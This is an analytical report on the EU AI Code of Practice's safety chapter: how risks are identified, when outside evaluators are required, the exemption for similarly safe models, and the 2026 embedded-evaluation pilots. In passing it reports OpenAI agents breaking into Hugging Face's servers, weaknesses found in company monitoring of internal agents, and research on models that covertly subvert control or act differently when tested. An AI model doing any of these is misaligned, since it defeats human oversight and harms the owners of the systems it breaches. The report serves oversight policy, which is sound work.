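The experts who led the drafting called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, but acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. AI Frontiers listed risk identification among the Code's main advances on current practice. CSET also thought the chapter went far beyond what companies were doing, and cited a report which found that fewer than half of the firms reviewed disclosed substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Requiring companies to consider four specified risks is a real improvement on that practice.

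Other reactions were positive but less specific. Gil Gasiola called the Code a "promising step forward" in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), but noted that companies would judge risks by their own criteria. Anthropic welcomed the assessment of catastrophic risks, particularly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That part of the Code is the closest to Anthropic's existing work, so the company's support is weak evidence about the rest.

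The law firm Gilbert + Tobin accurately described fundamental rights as an "only if you find it" category. Hacker and colleagues see the result as a compromise that leaves a "fundamental rights gap". They acknowledge that discrimination, environmental damage and false information can still be covered through the second route, but doubt that companies or the AI Office will look at them in practice when the Code focuses so clearly on the four specified risks. They think large-scale discrimination or the systematic production of false information could threaten society as seriously as those four.

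Gardhouse and colleagues identify a more practical problem. A model's provider must watch for systemic risks throughout the model's life, but it often can't see the harm that arises in a particular use. The firms that build or use the product are closer to the harm, but many of their duties under the Act apply before the product is in use. This affects the second route most. A provider can test a model's hacking skills in a laboratory, but it may learn about unfair hiring only from employers or rejected applicants. The Code requires monitoring after release and lists user feedback and talks with affected groups as possible methods. Such monitoring could supply the missing information, but it is compulsory only for risks the provider has already identified.

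*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) objects that the Code gives companies too little practical guidance on turning measurable levels and risk indicators into a working system. The blank space in METR's sample and companies' own levels both support this criticism. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), OpenAI's levels were mostly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests or numerical limits. Google DeepMind's level for manipulation was still exploratory. So "measurable" may not mean much in practice, even for the specified risks.

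The drafters asked the Commission to limit enforcement to frontier-specific risks. Granting this request would change little formally, since specificity is already an essential characteristic. But it would reassure companies that nobody was likely to challenge a narrow search for risks, which would weaken the second route.

### Whether anyone has found a fifth risk

No provider appears to have published a framework or model report that identifies a systemic risk beyond the four specified ones. The broadest comparison of company frameworks with Measure 2.1 is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which covers frameworks from April to September 2025. It found frameworks from five companies but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

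| Company | Main risks in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations under study |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
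| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |

The Code includes automated research and self-improvement under loss of control, so they are not extra categories. Most of the companies did not cover all four specified risks. Only Google DeepMind had a category for manipulation, and Anthropic had left persuasion out because it was "not yet sufficiently understood".

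These frameworks are imperfect evidence about compliance with the Code because they were general safety policies, three of them predate the Code's duties, and Meta never signed it. Some did provide for new risks. Google DeepMind promised to keep looking for other areas of severe harm, and Meta held workshops with outside experts. But Meta was looking for other catastrophic risks, so participants in such workshops would be unlikely to raise unfair hiring.

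In December 2025, Anthropic announced a new compliance framework that covered cyber offence, the four kinds of weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, its description of the framework also included harmful manipulation, so the categories now match the Code's four. Anthropic uses the framework to comply with California's law and "other regulatory requirements".

Anthropic also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but describes that work separately from the framework. A company can investigate a harm seriously without treating it as a systemic risk. It then doesn't have to give the AI Office acceptance criteria for that harm, and the Code doesn't stop it from releasing a model that does badly in tests for it.

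Outside researchers have started to use the Code's four categories. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public index that grades models on them, using existing safety tests, reworded versions of those tests, and tasks for AI agents. The index should make claims about the four risks easier to check, but it doesn't compare old and new models on discrimination or privacy. A provider would need that comparison to show that such a risk is specific to frontier models.

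The lack of a fifth risk doesn't prove that companies have failed to look for one. Some harms, such as faked sexual images, probably aren't systemic under the Act's definition. That is much less obvious for discrimination by autonomous agents, and an outsider can't tell whether a company considered this risk and ruled it out or never considered it.

The AI Office should know more, because Measure 7.3 requires every model report to describe how the company searched for other risks, though it doesn't explicitly require a reason for each risk the company rejected. METR's sample company would publish those reasons in its model cards, the public documents that accompany a release. Under the Code, signatories are required to publish only summaries. CSET notes that even this requirement applies only when a model might pose more risk than others on the EU market and publication is necessary to assess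 or reduce that risk. Unless companies volunteer more, the public would learn how many reports identify a fifth risk only if the AI Office disclosed the number, which it could do without naming any company.

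## When the Code requires outside evaluators

Once a company has identified a systemic risk, it has to test its model for that risk, and the Code normally requires outsiders to test it too. The AI Act itself has no such requirement. Article 55 doesn't specify who does the testing, and recital 114 mentions independent external testing only "as appropriate", alongside internal testing. The Code's drafters therefore had to decide when outside testing was appropriate, and companies and civil society groups argued about it until the last weeks of drafting.

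### From the first draft to the final text

The first draft, in November 2024, already called for independent testing before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. In the consultation that followed, some participants asked for a stricter rule and others for a purely voluntary one. Providers objected that experienced evaluators were scarce and feared that models would in effect need outside approval before sale.

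The European Commission's second draft required outside assessment for only some of a model's systemic risks. A risk needed outside assessment if the provider couldn't show that the new model added nothing to the danger from models already on the EU market. It also needed one if the provider lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the tests involved national security secrets. A provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests and explain why.

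The drafters considered this approach consistent with recital 114. To calm fears of a licensing system, they pointed out that providers could disagree with the assessors and would submit the results only when they released the model.

The third draft, in March 2025, reversed the second draft's approach by making outside assessment the default. Under the European Commission's text, signatories had to obtain independent external assessments before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exclude themselves, while cep, a European policy think tank, complained in its *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* of severe restrictions on external audits. The Institute was right about the change from the second draft. cep's complaint makes more sense as a comparison with the first draft, which had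 not yet spelled out exceptions.

Industry wanted the requirement removed. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when three conditions were met: the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked internal expertise, and qualified assessors were available. The second draft had joined the first two conditions with "or", so either was enough. Under the paper's proposal, the companies with the most advanced models would have been the least likely to face an outside check, because a large developer with its own biologists and security specialists would rarely lack expertise.

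Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position paper for the think tank Interface, argued instead for third-party assessment by default. They would have exempted only providers that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor.

The requirement for third-party evaluators survived what Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, calls "earlier discussions about removing" it. The blog doesn't identify who took part in them. On 24 June 2025, *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a new draft kept third-party evaluators but set conditions under which companies could use internal teams. The next day, the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to the Commission's president in support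 of mandatory third-party testing (CAIDP, *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*).

The final Code includes Interface's exemption almost exactly, since it gives a public call open for 20 business days (four weeks) as its example of a sufficient search. But it also keeps an exemption that Interface didn't want, for models no more dangerous than an accepted one.

### Which risks trigger the requirement

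Appendix 3.5 of the final chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires outside evaluators to test a model "with regards to the systemic risk". Read in context, this means every systemic risk the signatory has identified. Commitment 3 requires the signatory to analyse each identified risk, Measure 3.2 makes model evaluations part of that analysis, and Appendix 3 explains how to carry them out. None of these provisions separates the four specified risks from the others. The drafters did so in Measure 4.1, on risk levels, and would presumably have done so here if they had wanted to.

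A signatory that identifies large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk therefore needs outside evaluators for it, just as it does for cyber offence. Technology's Legal Edge describes external evaluation as mandatory "in most circumstances" and mentions no limit to the four specified risks. This is modest support, because the post summarises the whole Code and doesn't discuss whether such a limit exists. The Commission's 2025 guidelines don't settle the question either, since they address which models and providers the Act covers. Signatories must interpret the Code in line with any guidance from the AI Office, so the Office could clarify the point.

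This reading gives a company that is unsure whether discrimination by its model is a systemic risk an incentive to decide that it isn't, because deciding that it is means paying for outside tests. And because the evaluators come in only after the company has drawn up its list of risks, no outsider has to check whether the list is complete.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" with regard to that risk. Appendix 2 defines both terms.

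The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. **It has an accepted status.** Either it was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its provider found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report.
2. **The signatory knows it well enough.** The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, it assumes it only if the signatory has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters.
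3. **Nothing else suggests that it is unsafe.** There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

Under the first condition, a model can serve as a reference even if nobody has ever assessed it under the Code. OpenAI could in principle use o3, for example. The provision was included because no company had yet submitted a report under the Code in July 2025, so there would otherwise have been no reference models at all. It matters more for small, cheap models that only match the frontier models of mid-2025 than for new frontier models, which are far more capable.

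The second condition favours established companies. A new developer has no earlier model of its own and can't inspect its competitors' closed models. It could use a downloadable model, but the parameters alone may not provide enough information.

The new model must then pass three tests against the reference:

1. **Scenarios.** After identifying the risks, the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
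2. **Benchmarks.** The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory can disregard a minor gain in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk.
3. **Other differences.** No known change in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think the risk has grown.

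For benchmarks and other differences, the signatory must also allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows that it is dangerous, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

Siméon Campos, in *The EU Code of Practice*, called this exemption "a pretty broad ranging clause" that helps focus the Code on the frontier. Besides the outside evaluation, it exempts the signatory from giving independent evaluators free access to the model after release and from publishing a summary of its report.

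The Code doesn't make clear whether an exempted model can become the reference for the next one. The reference must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment", and under Appendix 2, exempted steps count as missing parts of that process, which suggests that an exempted model can't qualify. A company might argue that it completed everything the Code required. If the AI Office accepted that argument, small increases could add up. After ten releases that each scored 2% higher than the one before, the last would score about 22% higher than the model that outsiders had tested.

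### A model that is exempt for one risk only

The exemption applies risk by risk, so a company may need outside evaluators for some tests of a model but not others. In the table, an imaginary company is about to release the successor to a model it has already put through the full assessment. The table shows one benchmark per risk for simplicity, but the Code requires the new model to pass all the relevant ones.

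| Risk | Materially different scenario | Old score | New score | Other relevant change | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | None | 61% | 60% | None | Exempt |
| Cyber offence | None | 38% | 52% | None | Required |
| Loss of control | The company will let the model run training experiments unattended | 44% | 44% | None | Required |
| Harmful manipulation | None | 70% | 70% | The model can now hold spoken conversations | Required |

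The model fails a different test for each of the last three risks. Cyber offence is the simplest case, because the score has clearly risen. For loss of control, the scores are the same, but unattended experiments create a new way for it to happen. For manipulation, the company has to judge whether a persuasive voice would materially increase the risk. The company could argue that the voice wouldn't, and no outsider would have to agree before release.

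The weapons result is less secure than it looks. Suppose the score had risen from 61% to 63% on a test with 200 questions. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the first score is

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 200) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points, so a two-point rise could easily be chance. The company might dismiss it as a negligible error. But the same noise could hide a real improvement of several points, and the Code's safety margin is meant to protect against exactly that. A company that uses a short, noisy test should therefore find it harder to qualify for the exemption. Since the Code gives no figure for the margin, whether this happens depends on how closely the AI Office examines the company's justification, which must appear in the model report.

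### When a company can't appoint an evaluator

A signatory may also proceed without outside evaluators if it "fail[s] to appoint" adequately qualified ones, despite starting its search early and promptly notifying any it has identified. The second draft required a failure to *identify* them. The new wording is looser, because a company can identify a suitable evaluator and still fail to agree on a fee, a date or a confidentiality clause. The Code doesn't address whether a company that makes an unreasonable offer has met the search requirement. Such a company would have trouble showing good faith, but the AI Office might not hear the evaluator's side.

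The company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the earlier cyber offence example, the model passed if the company divided its limit by two and failed if it divided by three. A company might use the smaller margin after an outside evaluation and the larger one without one. The Code doesn't say how large the adjustment should be, so another company could make a token adjustment and release the same model.

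Under Measure 7.4, the model report must justify the absence of outside evaluators if "no" independent evaluator was involved. A company that hired one for cyber offence but none for manipulation might therefore claim that it owes no explanation. The AI Office would have good grounds to disagree, because Appendix 3.5 applies to each risk separately.

### Who the evaluators are and what they get

An outside evaluator must know the relevant field well and have experience testing models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them.

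The evaluator must also be independent, financially and otherwise, of the signatory and its subsidiaries and associates, with contractual safeguards and a suitable policy on conflicts of interest. The signatory can still choose and pay the evaluator, but must explain the choice in its report. It is hard to say when a fee makes an evaluator dependent. An evaluator is probably independent if it gets 5% of its income from one developer and probably isn't if it gets 80%, but the Code sets no threshold.

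Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of support as the company's own testing teams under Appendix 3.4:

- **Access to the model.** This includes, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that hasn't learned to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators may also need the model's written reasoning, the raw scores it gives to possible next words, or the internal values it computes along the way.
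- **Information.** Evaluators may need the model's instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results.
- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Resources.** Evaluators need enough computing power, staff and engineering help to run long tests, repeat them and fix faults that make the model look weaker than it is.

Evaluators especially need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If they can only test the public version and it refuses to help make a virus, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters because someone who stole the model could remove those safeguards.

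Much of this depends on what counts as "adequate" and "appropriate". The company judges that first, but it must tell the AI Office what access and resources it gave the evaluators, either in its report or by having the evaluators tell the Office directly. It also can't store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without their permission, because it could otherwise train the model to do well on the same questions next time.

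A company that holds a public call for evaluators for 20 business days and then gives them 20 business days to test needs about eight weeks. It can hold the call while still training the model, so the search needn't delay the release. The lighter tests that the Code requires during development don't have to involve outside evaluators.

The evaluators can't stop a release. The company attaches their reports if they are available and confidentiality allows it, and explains whether and how their input affected its decision. The second draft of the Code would have required the company to record any disagreement with the evaluators' conclusions. The final wording is vaguer, but an honest explanation of a decision to overrule an evaluator would still have to mention the disagreement.

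### Free access after release

Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, requires signatories to let independent evaluators study a model after its release. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria they use to select applicants. They can be stricter about the least protected version and give it to fewer people. As with evaluation before release, a similarly safe or safer model is exempt for the risk in question.

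Before release, a company hires an outside evaluator to investigate a risk it has already identified. After release, researchers can apply for access to study their own questions, and they may find something the company never thought of.

The company also can't sue these evaluators or cut off their access because of their tests or published findings, as long as they don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. To keep this protection, they must also follow the company's public procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless publication would, for example, materially increase the systemic risk.

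Thirty business days is about six weeks, shorter than the 60-day notice period suggested in the second draft in December 2024. That draft also suggested that researchers should normally get access within 30 days of a formal request, but the final Code sets no such deadline. A company could accept an application and still provide access too late to be useful.

The promise not to retaliate appears only in the rules on access after release. An evaluator hired before release must rely on its contract for the right to publish, although the Code expects evaluators to keep control over publishing their findings. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed external evaluation but called for strong legal protection for evaluators and more detailed guidance on evaluation before and after release.

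### What outsiders don't have to check

Soder and Oueslati described third-party assessment as both tests of the model and an independent review of how the provider manages risk, but the final Code requires only the tests.

The company reviews its own adherence to its safety framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to think something is wrong. The Code calls for someone to give the board assurance about risk management, but a head of internal audit can fill that role, with external assurance "as appropriate". The second draft encouraged signatories to have outsiders examine their frameworks and reports as a whole, but the final Code does not.

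Suppose a company promises three rounds of tests for biological risk in its framework, then skips the last one to meet a launch date. The outside biologists may evaluate the model well and never learn that the company skipped a round. The company's yearly review should record the failure. If it doesn't, the AI Office would have to learn of it from the company's own documents or from a whistleblower.

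The Code requires outside security reviews under narrower conditions than outside model evaluations. Under Appendix 4.5, a company needs a review only if it judges its own expertise inadequate, so companies that underestimate their weaknesses are the most likely to skip it. Companies must also arrange frequent simulated attacks on their networks and buildings, but their own staff can carry them out. A model is exempt from the entire security commitment if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

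### Whether the requirement is too heavy

The legal objection is that the Code goes beyond the Act. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, says that the negotiators explicitly rejected mandatory external assessments. If so, the Code revived a requirement they had rejected. But signing the Code is voluntary. Recital 114 also supports industry's position less than its lobby papers suggest. It calls for internal or external testing "as appropriate", which implies that internal testing alone may sometimes be inappropriate. The recital supports neither a free choice for companies nor outside testing in every case, and requiring outside testing by default, with exceptions, is a reasonable way to apply it.

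The practical objection is stronger. *Key Considerations* argues that the science of evaluation is young, that few experts can assess systemic risks, and that nobody has established how to tell a valid external test from a poor one. Compulsory tests could then use up scarce money and staff without making anyone safer. The Code deals with the shortage of experts by exempting companies that search for an evaluator and can't find one, but this doesn't help if a company appoints someone who meets the formal criteria and produces a weak test. Soder and Oueslati think a firm requirement would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market. They also want the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which would address quality more directly than the Code does.

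Companies also objected to the access terms. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another paper in the German lobby register, complained that "non-restrictive" access, engineering support and computing budgets went far beyond current practice. It suggested that companies could rely instead on outside research, disclosure schemes and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). The final Code dropped the word "non-restrictive" and lets companies impose security measures. Bug bounties help find ways around safeguards, but they are a poor substitute for a month-long study of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

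The cost is unlikely to seriously hinder the largest developers. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged even the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies. Smaller signatories can ask the AI Office for support or resources.

### Whether it is too weak

Soder and Oueslati compare a provider that relies on internal tests to a student who writes and grades their own exam. They argue that test design involves so much judgement that a company with a product to sell can skew the result without falsifying anything. The exemption for similarly safe models is open to the same criticism, since the company chooses the reference model, picks the light-weight benchmarks and decides whether the differences matter. The AI Office sees the justification only around the time of release, and a company acting in good faith may deliver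 the full report up to 15 business days later.

Even so, dropping the exemption altogether, as Interface proposes, seems excessive. A company that makes a model slightly cheaper to run, without changing what it can do, would have to commission new tests for every risk, and the few qualified evaluators would have less time for new frontier models. It would be better to let an outsider confirm the comparison, which would take far less work than a full evaluation.

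Soder and Oueslati also point out that EU law requires outside checks of medical devices and machinery, even syringes and boilers, and a yearly audit of the largest online platforms. The comparison is a good argument for independence in principle, but a weaker guide to what the checks would achieve, because evaluators of AI models lack the settled standards that boiler inspectors use.

Their historical examples expose a different weakness in the Code. They cite Enron and Wirecard to show that companies can't be trusted to check themselves, but both companies paid outside auditors who approved false accounts for years. The Code's evaluators are in a similar position because the company they test selects and usually pays them. An evaluator that wants to work for the company again has a reason to be lenient, even if it meets the definition of independence.

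The benefit to small European firms is also smaller than Interface hoped. Soder and Oueslati argued that start-ups have to accept large developers' models on "take it or leave it" terms and can't demand proof of safety the way a carmaker can from its suppliers. Independent results would give them that proof. But under the final Code, the evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, and a start-up sees them only if the evaluator or the developer publishes them.

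## External evaluation in practice since 2025

The Code's rules on outside evaluators apply only to companies that have signed its safety and security chapter, so they do not apply to Meta, which signed no part of the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It has the same external evaluation commitments as companies that signed the whole Code, but it must find its own way to comply with the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

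Meta still has to comply with Article 55. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office expects providers either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's in a "gap analysis". It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office knows less about how they work. Meta doesn't have to hire outside evaluators, but not having them would be an obvious gap in such an analysis, and Meta would have to argue that its own staff's tests were good enough.

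### What outsiders have examined

Most outside testing still works as it did before the Code. Shortly before release, the evaluator gets access to a version of the model through an API, which lets other computers send it questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute GovAI, mentions some better forms of access. METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, have tested models without their usual safeguards, and METR has tested some of the most advanced models that companies use internally.

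In their own safety frameworks, the companies commit to less than the Code requires. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". All three have signed the Code, so they must meet its requirements despite the looser wording in their frameworks.

In March 2026, outsiders also began to examine systems inside the companies, starting with METR at Anthropic. METR then worked at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. METR's October 2026 report *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* describes a further exercise at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. The table combines these sources with Apollo Research's *A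 Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Company and date | Outside team | Subject | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | METR | Monitoring of AI agents used inside the company | Some of the monitoring systems | One person for three weeks |
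| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident | On site, but without the model involved or direct access to relevant infrastructure data | Six days |
| OpenAI, report in October 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | Monitoring of internal agents | Deep access to the monitoring system | Two people for three weeks |
| OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Six people for four months |
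| OpenAI, announced November 2026 | METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records | First phase covers one training run |
| OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | On-site review of the tests | Six weeks |

The fourth pilot, with the interpretability company Goodfire, is harder to class as external evaluation. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

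The completed projects found problems. METR discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood found that the company wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their test began. These findings are good evidence that outsiders can add to a company's own checks, even in a short visit.

They also had clear limits. After the Hugging Face incident, the two organisations had so much material to analyse that they delegated a substantial part of it to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. Such an investigation can produce solid findings, but a lack of findings is weak evidence of what happened in the material that no person read.

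All six projects in the table are about loss of control. None tests whether people could use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks or to manipulate voters. Transluce will look at tests for manipulation, but it treats manipulation as misbehaviour by the model rather than as a tool for a political campaign. For these risks, the Code's requirement still depends on the older kind of testing before release.

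None of the projects covers discrimination, privacy or threats to democracy either. The Code wouldn't require evaluation of these risks unless the company had first identified them as systemic, which no provider appears to have done. Outsiders can work on such harms without waiting for a company to classify them as systemic. Transluce, for example, has announced an evaluation on mental health, a subject on the Code's longer list of possible risks.

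### Why evaluators want to work inside companies

The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop defines "embedded evaluation" as giving qualified, independent outsiders employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The first visits to Anthropic and OpenAI fit this definition only loosely because they were short.

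Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of the finished model aren't enough:

- Some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before its release.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every use.
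- Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates the first two. The models were still in internal testing, and the Code doesn't require outside evaluators for the lighter tests during development. OpenAI could have followed every rule on external evaluation before release without any outsider seeing the systems that failed. Apollo has a professional interest here because it wants to do this work, but its argument is correct on this point.

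Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators inside a company can follow up unexpected findings, and can respond faster to an incident because they already know the systems. Access on company premises can also be more secure than remote access. The main drawbacks are the time it takes from the company's staff and the risk that evaluators will see trade secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated projects, and restricting their later employment with competitors.

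They recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on what those agents can do, and the alignment of models throughout development. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and a company that refuses a request should explain why. The work should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators should take serious unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government authority.

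Charnock and colleagues support the idea with examples from nuclear power, banking and food production, where on-site inspection is normal. But inspectors in those industries typically work for a public authority and have a legal right to enter. The inspectors stationed at US nuclear plants, for example, work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Embedded AI evaluators are there because a company agreed to let them in, and in most cases it could decline to renew the agreement. The comparison shows that continuous inspection is practical, but not that it works as well by invitation.

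### The terms of access

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman soon promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and others responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an association of 12 research organisations. The signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set five conditions:

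1. Evaluators are independent. No AI company owns or governs them, they do no other significant business with the company, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
2. Companies use several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can remove only certain sensitive information, and only for a limited time.
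4. Companies can't retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators have funding that would survive such results.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The letter and the GovAI paper agree on most points, but they aren't entirely independent sources, because two people who co-wrote the paper also signed the letter.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is narrower and more concrete. The AI developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them. In its OpenAI pilot, Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring their reasoning could detect it. Specific claims make it harder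 to end an assessment with a vague statement that the developer takes safety seriously. However, problems outside the agreed claims may get no attention.

The OpenAI pilots meet some of the Forum's conditions. They involve several organisations, and OpenAI has published rules on conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and publication. Apollo can explain what it wasn't allowed to see. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

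The evaluators' access is much further from what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

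Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says the team skipped a safety test, but Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't report what the engineer said. It can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Staff know about things that nobody wrote down, so the rule removes much of the value of talking to them, though it does protect OpenAI against rumours.

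Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but fairly concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. The pilots still go well beyond a few weeks of questions through an API, and Apollo's six people will have far more time than METR's one person had at Anthropic.

The AI Office now wants to learn what good practice would look like. For its January workshop, it asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how long evaluations should last, who should settle disputes about their scope, and when a company may delay or censor a report. Other questions concern limits on staff moving between evaluators and companies, and whether an authority such as the AI Office should publicly grade embedded evaluators.

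The questions matter because much of what the Code requires depends on how words like "adequate" and "appropriate" are interpreted. The AI Office can't add obligations to the Code through a workshop, but the Code already requires state-of-the-art evaluation. As companies host more embedded evaluators, the Office could more easily argue that this requirement includes them for some risks.

### How the AI Office plans to score evaluators

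The AI Office had already started working out who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. It built a "Network of Evaluators" through workshops in December 2024 and April 2025. At the April workshop, participants reviewed one another's assessments to help the Commission prepare a law on evaluation methods, according to *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Bertuzzi expected that the peer review might increase companies' worries about confidentiality.

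In June 2026, the Office invited applications for a workshop on evaluators hired by providers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) required applicants to have either experience of high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models or a strong record of published work on governing systemic risks. The Office chose 20 organisations, and 19 took part on 15 July.

The Office presented a scheme for scoring evaluators on two things, which the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report on 21 October, describes in outline:

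- **Qualification:** knowledge of the relevant field, plus the skills needed to evaluate a model for systemic risk. A virologist who has never tested a model would have only the first.
- **Independence:** freedom from the provider's financial, managerial or operational influence.

The participants were mostly positive, but they asked for clarification of the scoring system and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. These criteria are the hardest to turn into numbers. The Code sets no limit on an evaluator's income from one developer, so the scheme has to set its own. The scheme also needs a way to decide whether, for example, having a former OpenAI employee on the board affects an evaluator's independence, and for how long.

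Adding the expertise and independence scores together would be a mistake, because an evaluator that takes a large payment from the company it tests could make up for its poor independence by having excellent biologists. Requiring a minimum score on each would avoid this.

The report gives the AI Office's current views, which the Office says may change as the field develops, so the scheme isn't law. Companies still have a fairly clear warning, because the Office judges whether they have complied. A company that hires a low-scoring evaluator can expect questions about whether it has met the Code's requirement.

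The scheme doesn't cover the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations. The Act has separate requirements for them.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

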